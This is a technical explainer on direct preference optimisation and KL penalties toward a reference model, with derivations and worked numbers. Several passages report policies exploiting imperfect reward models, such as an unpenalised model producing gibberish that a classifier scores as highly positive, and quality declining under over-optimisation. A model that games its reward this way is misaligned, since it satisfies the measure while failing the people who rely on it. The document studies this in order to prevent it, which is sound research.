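# Penalising deviation from a reference model in direct preference optimisation: effects on reward margin, stability and response length

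## What is preference optimisation, and what does it mean to anchor it to a reference model?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labelled to show which response a person (or another model) judged better. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a separate reward model and continual sampling of new text. DPO needs only the labelled pairs, one loss function and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood before preference training.

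Anchoring means penalising the model for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy. DPO already does some of this because its loss measures every change against the reference. A developer can also add an explicit penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

### Responses as probabilities

Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, describes a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and repeating the step produces a response. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

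$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. These products become unmanageably small within a few dozen tokens, so practitioners add logarithms instead, which here gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 ≈ −4.61. Because each further token adds a number that is zero or negative, a long response can have a log-probability of −200 and still be ordinary text.

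A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for winner and loser). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labellers two summaries of a Reddit post, asked which was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. The labels are noisy, and on a subset of the task the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A plain pair also doesn't record how much better the chosen response was.

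### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The divergence is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is an average over responses drawn from the policy, while forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is an average over responses drawn from the reference.

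Suppose only two responses exist, A and B, and the reference gives each of them 50%. Training then shifts the policy towards A:

| Policy (A / B) | Reverse KL, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

In the second row, reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. In the last row, the policy never produces B, so B drops out of the average and reverse KL stays bounded, while forward KL is unbounded. Reverse KL does become large when the policy often produces responses that are very rare under the reference. If the policy gave 10% to a third response that the reference produced one time in a million, that response alone would contribute 1.15 nats. Lambert's *Lecture 10* uses the standard names, mode-seeking for reverse KL and mass-covering for forward KL.

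Practitioners estimate reverse KL because they can't sum over all possible texts. They sample responses from the policy, score each one under both models, and average the differences in log-probability. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small divergence can mean a large difference in probability. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a version of GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations of 24 tokens and aimed for a divergence of 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 22,000 times more probable under the tuned model than under the original.

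### The RLHF objective and the reason for its penalty

RLHF first turns the pairs into a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. (That small fact does a lot of work below.) Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, then train the policy with reinforcement learning to maximise

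$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of drift. In token-level implementations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token as $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability.

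Even when the reward is trained on human preferences, a penalty for drifting from the reference model is useful because the reward model is trained on a narrow range of text, mostly similar to the reference model's own output, and its scores on other text are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward for writing positive continuations of passages from novels. The unpenalised policy answered each of the sample prompts with the same string of gibberish, full of repetitions of "easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced only slightly more varied gibberish. So besides adding diversity, the penalty keeps the text within the range where the classifier's scores are meaningful.

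Stiennon and colleagues found a subtler version in 2020 with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They trained several summarisation policies at different values of $\beta$ and had labellers compare the output with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the labellers' judgements diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. This effect is called over-optimisation. The most extreme policy had moved 250 nats from its starting point, on a task where summaries were under 48 tokens.

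Those are old, small models, and some practice has since changed. Lambert reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models, have dropped the penalty for deviating from a reference model. In a recipe for terminal agents that he co-wrote, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set $\beta$ to zero. Such systems learn largely from checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, and Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The case for the penalty is therefore narrower, but it remains for DPO on human comparisons, which still learns from a finite sample of fallible judgements.

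### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with the same penalised objective and solved it on paper. Writing the KL term as an average over the policy's responses and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \tilde\pi(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

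Here $\tilde\pi$ is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The expression then becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore

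$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is low, a modest difference in reward can move the optimal policy far from the reference. In the two-response example, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 73% at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

As a recipe for building a model the formula is hopeless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are more than $10^{112}$ responses of 24 tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

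$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models, whose log-probabilities are easy to compute. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, and the result is the DPO loss:

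$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio of a response, $\rho(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and the reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss falls as the margin grows.

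Dropping $Z(x)$ changes neither the preferences the reward implies nor the optimal policy, because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount contains exactly one that takes the form of $\beta$ times a log-ratio, provided the reference gives every response some probability. This result concerns the exact optimum, so how far $\beta$ limits drift in a real run on finite data must be tested empirically.

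### One pair in numbers

Set $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, and suppose that some way into training the two models assign these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −42.0 | −52.0 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −45.0 | −47.0 |
| Log-ratio | +3.0 | −5.0 |
| Implicit reward (× 0.1) | +0.30 | −0.50 |

The margin is 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. The logistic function converts this to a preference probability of only 0.69, even though the chosen response has become about 20 times more probable than it was under the reference and the rejected one about 148 times less probable. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371. At $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 4.0 and a loss of 0.018. A margin of 0.80 requires a gap of 8 nats between the log-ratios at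 $\beta=0.1$, but only 1.6 nats at $\beta=0.5$.

Each pair pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The logistic factor is 0.31 for this pair. It shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little.

Papers define the reward margin differently, so published values may not be directly comparable. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) leaves $\beta$ out of the implicit reward margin, which would make the margin 8.0 for the pair above.

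Before the first update, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. Since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, the loss for every pair is $-\log\tfrac12 = \log 2 \approx 0.693$, regardless of $\beta$ or response length. If a plain DPO run starts at a different loss, either the two models differ or the code is scoring them differently.

### Two anchors

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit in the loss's use of the reference model. No term in the DPO loss computes a KL divergence. The constraint comes from the loss's derivation and is expressed through $\beta$, the coefficient that converts log-ratios into rewards.

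An explicit penalty adds the missing term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This section uses reverse KL as its example, but developers can also use the other direction, and there are several ways to estimate either one. Lambert lists a 2024 method that also adds a second term to DPO, in this case the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, to keep that response's absolute probability high. The notation can be confusing because Lambert also writes $\lambda$ for the penalty coefficient in RLHF and notes that in practice people often write $\beta$, whereas DPO with an explicit penalty has both coefficients in the same loss, with different roles. The KL term is zero at the start of training, so the total loss still starts at 0.693 whatever the value of $\lambda$.

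The difference shows up if both of the policy's log-probabilities for the pair above fall by 10 nats, to −52 and −62. The log-ratios become −7 and −15 and the implicit rewards −0.70 and −1.50, so the margin is still 0.80. The DPO loss is still 0.371 at $\beta=0.1$, and the shift would leave it unchanged at any other $\beta$ too. Yet both responses are now 22,000 times less probable, and the probability they lost has gone to other responses, about which the pair contains no information. A KL term averaged over the policy's own samples covers those other responses too, and penalises them wherever the policy has made them more likely than the reference did.

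## Does DPO already keep the model close to its reference?

DPO keeps a model only loosely close to its reference. The KL control that papers often describe as built in holds for the exact optimum. When training on a finite set of pairs, β influences how far apart the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses move, but the loss does not limit the probability of text that appears in no pair. If the same response in a pair is always labelled as preferred, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, however large the gap already is.

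### The two effects of β

With Δ for the gap between the two log-ratios, the margin is βΔ and the update weight from the previous section is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The β in front scales up every update, while the β inside the logistic function makes the weight shrink sooner as the gap widens:

| Gap Δ, nats | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
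| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | 0.00000015 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 |

At the start of training, the gradient is 50 times larger with β = 0.5 than with β = 0.01, but by the time the gap reaches 10 nats, it is smaller. A pair has lost about nine-tenths of its initial weight when its margin reaches 3, which requires a gap of 6 nats at β = 0.5, 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 300 nats at β = 0.01.

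This is why texts on DPO seem to disagree about β. In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty on drift, so a high β should hold the policy closer to the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) says that β scales the margin and so controls "how strongly the policy is encouraged to move away" from the reference. This could be read as saying that a high β causes drift, although the same passage also calls β a regularisation strength. A high β does give larger gradients at the start, but they fade at a smaller gap, and this seems to matter more over the whole of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models at seven values of β and found that the final KL clearly depended on β, with lower values allowing more drift.

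The optimiser also reduces the early effect of β. Those runs used RMSProp, which, like the more common Adam, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Doubling β doubles every gradient at the start of training, but the division cancels most of the change. The gradient's scale matters again when the loss has another term, such as an explicit KL penalty, because β then sets the relative weight of the preference term.

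So when two runs differ only in β, its value predicts which will drift further from the reference, but β alone doesn't determine the size of the drift in nats. In the same experiments, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings.

### No finite optimum when the labels agree

Suppose many labellers compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them choose the first. The average DPO loss for that pair is

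$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and it reaches its minimum where $\beta\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 73% of labellers agree, the best margin is about 1, a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1. At 90% agreement the best gap is 22 nats, and at 99% it is 46. At 100% the minimum disappears. The loss is then just $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which falls for ever as Δ grows, and this is so at every positive β.

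Real data looks like the 100% case much more often than real opinion does. Preference datasets usually hold one label per pair, so a comparison on which people would split 73 to 27 enters the loss as a unanimous verdict. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a Google DeepMind paper that first appeared in 2023, traced the problem to the way the RLHF objective values a preference. They wrote a more general objective,

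$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from some fixed distribution and $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$. If Ψ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ equals the difference in reward and the objective is RLHF again. But log-odds go to infinity as a preference approaches certainty, so a certain preference is worth any amount of KL.

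Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. A preference is then worth at most 1, which at β = 0.1 pays for no more than 10 nats. The resulting loss on a pair is

$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

so training aims for a fixed gap, 5 nats at β = 0.1, and pulls the two log-ratios back together if they overshoot. DPO's weight never changes sign. According to a survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also showed the difference in a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a few options with no language involved, where DPO could overfit and IPO avoided it. (Values of β for IPO don't always transfer between papers. The 2024 summarisation experiments used a version of the loss whose target is 1/β, twice as wide.)

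An optimum at infinity matters less than the algebra suggests when a run lasts only one or two passes through the data. The weight on a pair falls about a thousandfold as the margin rises from 3 to 10, so the gap grows ever more slowly and is still finite when the run ends. But this means that the learning rate and the number of steps partly determine how close the model stays to its reference, and training for longer at the same β lets it move further away.

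*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses but doesn't keep either probability near its value under the reference. The same is true of DPO. As a result, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains, some global optima of the DPO loss put nearly all the probability on responses that never appear in the training set and almost none on the chosen responses.

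### Responses outside the data

The two responses in a training pair contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence themselves. In the previous section's worked example, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −45 to −42. This adds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats to the reverse KL, because the policy still almost never produces that exact text. Almost all measurable drift comes from other responses, whose probabilities shift because they depend on the same parameters.

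Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem about coverage, which is how well the data represents the responses a policy might produce. They assume, in DPO's favour, that its implicit reward matches the true reward with a small mean squared error on responses drawn from the reference. They show that a policy can satisfy this assumption and still have unbounded reverse KL.

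Their counterexample needs only three responses, A, B and C. Here it is with numbers. The reference produces A and B half the time each and never produces C. The true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, and β = 1, so the optimal policy gives A 73.1% and B 26.9%. Now lower the implicit reward of both by 0.1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Optimal policy | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
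| Policy with both rewards 0.1 too low | 66.2% | 24.3% | 9.5% |

The probabilities must sum to one, so whatever A and B lose goes to C. The reward error is tiny on the responses the data covers. The reward gap between A and B is unchanged, so the DPO loss is still at its optimum. Yet the policy now produces C, which the reference never would, so the reverse KL is infinite. With β = 0.1, the same reward error of 0.1 would send 63% of the probability to C.

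A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinity is an idealisation, but the problem remains without it. If C had a log-probability of −200 under the reference, producing it 9.5% of the time would contribute about 19 nats. Song and colleagues prove that, if no policy can raise any response's probability above the reference's by more than a given factor, the DPO policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to that factor times the root-mean-square reward error. For a response at −200, though, the factor could be as large as $e^{200}$, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

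IPO fails in the same way. Its loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives C 90% and splits the rest between A and B in the right proportion still minimises it. Forward KL can also be large even when the mean squared error in reward is small. Suppose the reference produces some response once in 10,000 attempts and DPO overrates it by 10 units of reward. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but at β = 0.1 nearly all the probability moves to that response and forward KL is about 90 nats. Reverse KL is only about 9 nats because the response wasn't extremely rare under the reference.

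Rafailov and colleagues found something similar in a small 2024 simulation. They trained a recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, gave it three demonstrations and one preference between two paths, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss, which stops updating once the margin reaches 1). All three could move substantial probability onto paths that appeared in no preference pair. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO runs were noisy, and repeats with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as expected if the loss has many equally good minima.

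For online RLHF, which samples from the policy during training and charges it for KL on those samples, Song and colleagues prove a bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Here $R'$ is the largest absolute value the learned reward $\hat r$ can take. For the optimal policy, the log-ratio of a response is $\hat r/\beta-\log Z$, so the KL is the policy's average of $\hat r/\beta$ minus $\log Z$. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z$ is at least the reference's average of $\hat r/\beta$. Both averages lie between $-R'/\beta$ and $R'/\beta$, so the KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL is at most 20 nats.

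This result depends on the reward being bounded. If the reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, the same three-response example would be a counterexample for RLHF too. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no separate reward to clip, since its reward is β times a log-ratio, which has no upper bound. The KL bound for RLHF also applies only to the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which a real reinforcement learning run only approaches. Even when KL is bounded, the probability of an individual response can change enormously. Within a 20-nat limit, a response that the policy produces 10% of the time can still be around $e^{200}$ times more likely than under the reference.

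Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain how DPO can have a working anchor at the start of training and lose it later. Expand the loss on a pair around Δ = 0:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\approx 0.693-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

The linear term rewards a wider gap, while the squared term penalises it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would match that of reverse KL, up to a constant. In ordinary DPO the pairs come from the reference or some older model, so the match holds only while the policy is close to its starting point. In a four-option toy problem, the directions of the two gradients agreed well at high β. As β fell, the agreement quickly weakened and could turn negative, in which case a step that reduced the squared term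 would have increased the KL it was supposed to limit.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Many DPO runs lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss allows it because, with a fixed reference model, the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, but that doesn't explain why it is so common.

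Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, give a simple account. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let $c=\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ be the weight on the pair. For small steps on that pair, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

$$\text{chosen: } c\,\big(\|s_w\|^2-s_w\!\cdot s_l\big)\qquad\text{rejected: } c\,\big(s_w\!\cdot s_l-\|s_l\|^2\big)$$

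The chosen response's likelihood rises with the size of its own gradient and falls with that gradient's overlap with the rejected response's gradient. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a lot, so the overlap is typically positive. Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.8. The overlap is then 1.2, and the chosen response changes at a rate of −0.2$c$ and the rejected one at −1.05$c$. The margin grows while both responses become less likely. β appears only in $c$, which multiplies both rates, so changing β can't change whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely at that point. Chen and colleagues instead rebalance the two gradients so that the chosen one counts for more.

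Whether this does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. In every setting, the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while "Yes" gained probability.

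This happens because a model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. DPO moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and the subtraction removes much of what the two have in common, including their negative meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", a less similar pair, the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case, which is harmless.

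The same thing happened in 2024 when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, training it on pairs of its own responses with refusals marked as better. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models were already fairly safe before this training, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another.

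To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states (its internal vectors at each token). The score is the overlap between the summed states of the two responses minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum, the same comparison as in Chen and colleagues' equations. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chat preferences, subsets of 512 pairs with higher scores always produced larger falls in the chosen log-probability. For the refusal task, the researchers used a version of the score corrected for response length. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

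Song and colleagues defend falling likelihoods in one situation: when the best response isn't in the data. If neither member of a pair is very good, a policy that learns the right lesson should make both rarer and something better more common. A small version of their setup shows how this can happen. Give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), let the policy's log-odds depend linearly on these features, and start with each response at one third. Train on pairs that prefer the middle response to the first. The policy learns to favour the second feature, and the third response, which it never saw in training, has the most of it. By the time the third response reaches 87%, the chosen one has fallen to 12%. That is the right outcome if reward also rises with the second feature. (In the example as the paper prints it, the reward weights are the other way round and make the unseen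 response the worst of the three.)

Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, using preference data on only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average probability of chosen responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. This result depends on the shared features. When they removed the features and treated 500 responses as unrelated options, DPO still raised the average probability of responses absent from the data, but without any information about which of those were good.

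In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues gave another reason why a fall in the chosen responses' log-ratio need not be alarming. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO starts. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL and has to fall if the policy moves at all. In the group's summarisation runs, quality first rose and then fell as this average dropped. Song and colleagues doubt the premise, because the reference more commonly generates both responses in a pair, or neither. Both groups still agree that some displacement is compatible with improvement, and Razin and colleagues accept that it is probably often benign in general instruction tuning. The refusal experiment is a warning about pairs whose two responses mean nearly the same thing.

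### Over-optimisation without a reward model

If DPO's anchor were tight, it should at least prevent the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured that effect by letting one fixed reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels, optimised against the imperfect one, and tracked the score from the first. For reinforcement learning the true score followed a curve of the form

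$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. It climbs, peaks and then declines as the policy moves away.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model. They used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was trained for one pass with DPO, IPO or SLiC at seven values of β, and GPT-4 then compared its summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results are weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of around 3 percentage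 points, so the evidence for the rise and fall comes from the pattern across dozens of runs. The researchers also found a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset.

With low values of β, most runs produced their best summaries after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates at the batch size used. After that, KL kept rising and quality fell. This happened within the first pass through the data, so memorising repeated examples can't be the explanation.

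Over-optimisation depended on both model size and loss function. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same nominal β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation, which fits the argument for a fixed target gap. But within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly by the implicit reward was clearly related to summary quality, so a developer who tracks only those two measures won't see when quality starts to decline.

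These are small models from before 2025, and GPT-4 was the judge. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with Llama-3.2-3B, making two passes through the summarisation data and using the same fixed reward model for labelling and evaluation. At β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell as KL rose. Neither adding a supervised loss nor correcting for length prevented this. χPO, which adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL regularisation, held up better.

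Their own remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the two responses' joint probability under the policy to that under the reference, with a cap on extreme values. This is meant to make old pairs approximate fresh samples from the policy. For a pair with log-ratios of −7 and −15, like the one at the end of the previous section, the multiplier is $e^{-22}$, or about 3 in 10 billion, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. At β = 0.01, the policy settled at roughly 30 nats and its quality did not decline. On Anthropic's dialogue data, at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with this remedy to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO.

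The multiplier works much like early stopping, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because it switches off updates that would move the policy further from the reference. It can't lower the probability of a response that appears in no preference pair, but an explicit reverse-KL penalty can. Song and colleagues add one to DPO in their method, HyPO.

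## How is an explicit KL penalty added to DPO and computed?

A developer adds λ times a KL divergence to the DPO loss and minimises the sum. In practice, the KL term can only be estimated, and several estimates that look right give the wrong gradient or none.

Song and colleagues derive the sum from the problem of minimising the DPO loss while keeping reverse KL below 2R′/β, the limit they proved for online RLHF. The standard method for constrained problems replaces the limit with a penalty of λ per nat of KL. Each limit has a matching λ, but nobody knows R′ for real human preferences, so they tune λ instead. A fixed λ therefore discourages drift but does not guarantee any particular KL.

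### Reverse KL on the policy's own responses

Their algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), starts with a policy, a frozen reference and a dataset of pairs, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of stored preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss on those pairs.
3. Take prompts from the same dataset and generate new responses with the current policy. Nobody labels these responses, and no reward model scores them.
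4. Score each new response under both models and compute $K=\sum \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\mathrm{sg}[\rho(y)]$, where ρ(y) is the log-ratio.
5. Take one gradient step that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda K$, then go back to step 1.

The stop-gradient, sg, treats the log-ratio as a constant during differentiation. The gradient of $K$ is then each response's log-ratio times the gradient of its log-probability. If the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference does, the step pushes that probability down in proportion to the log-ratio.

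To see why this is the right gradient, differentiate reverse KL by the product rule, leaving out the prompt:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \rho(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)+\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The second sum equals $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. Probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and the sum vanishes. In the first sum, substitute $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$:

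$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

An average over fresh samples estimates this without bias, and HyPO's step 4 computes that average up to a factor of the batch size. The value of $K$ itself has no useful interpretation. For example, a response with a log-probability of −42 and a log-ratio of 3 contributes −126 to it. The mean of ρ over the new responses is a better quantity to log for monitoring drift.

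With few samples the gradient is noisy. Song and colleagues generate two responses per prompt and subtract from each log-ratio the log-ratio of the other response, a device known as a leave-one-out baseline. It adds no bias, because the two responses are independent and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. For one prompt the estimate becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\big(\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

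which looks a lot like a DPO update on a pair, with the response of lower log-ratio in the role of the chosen one.

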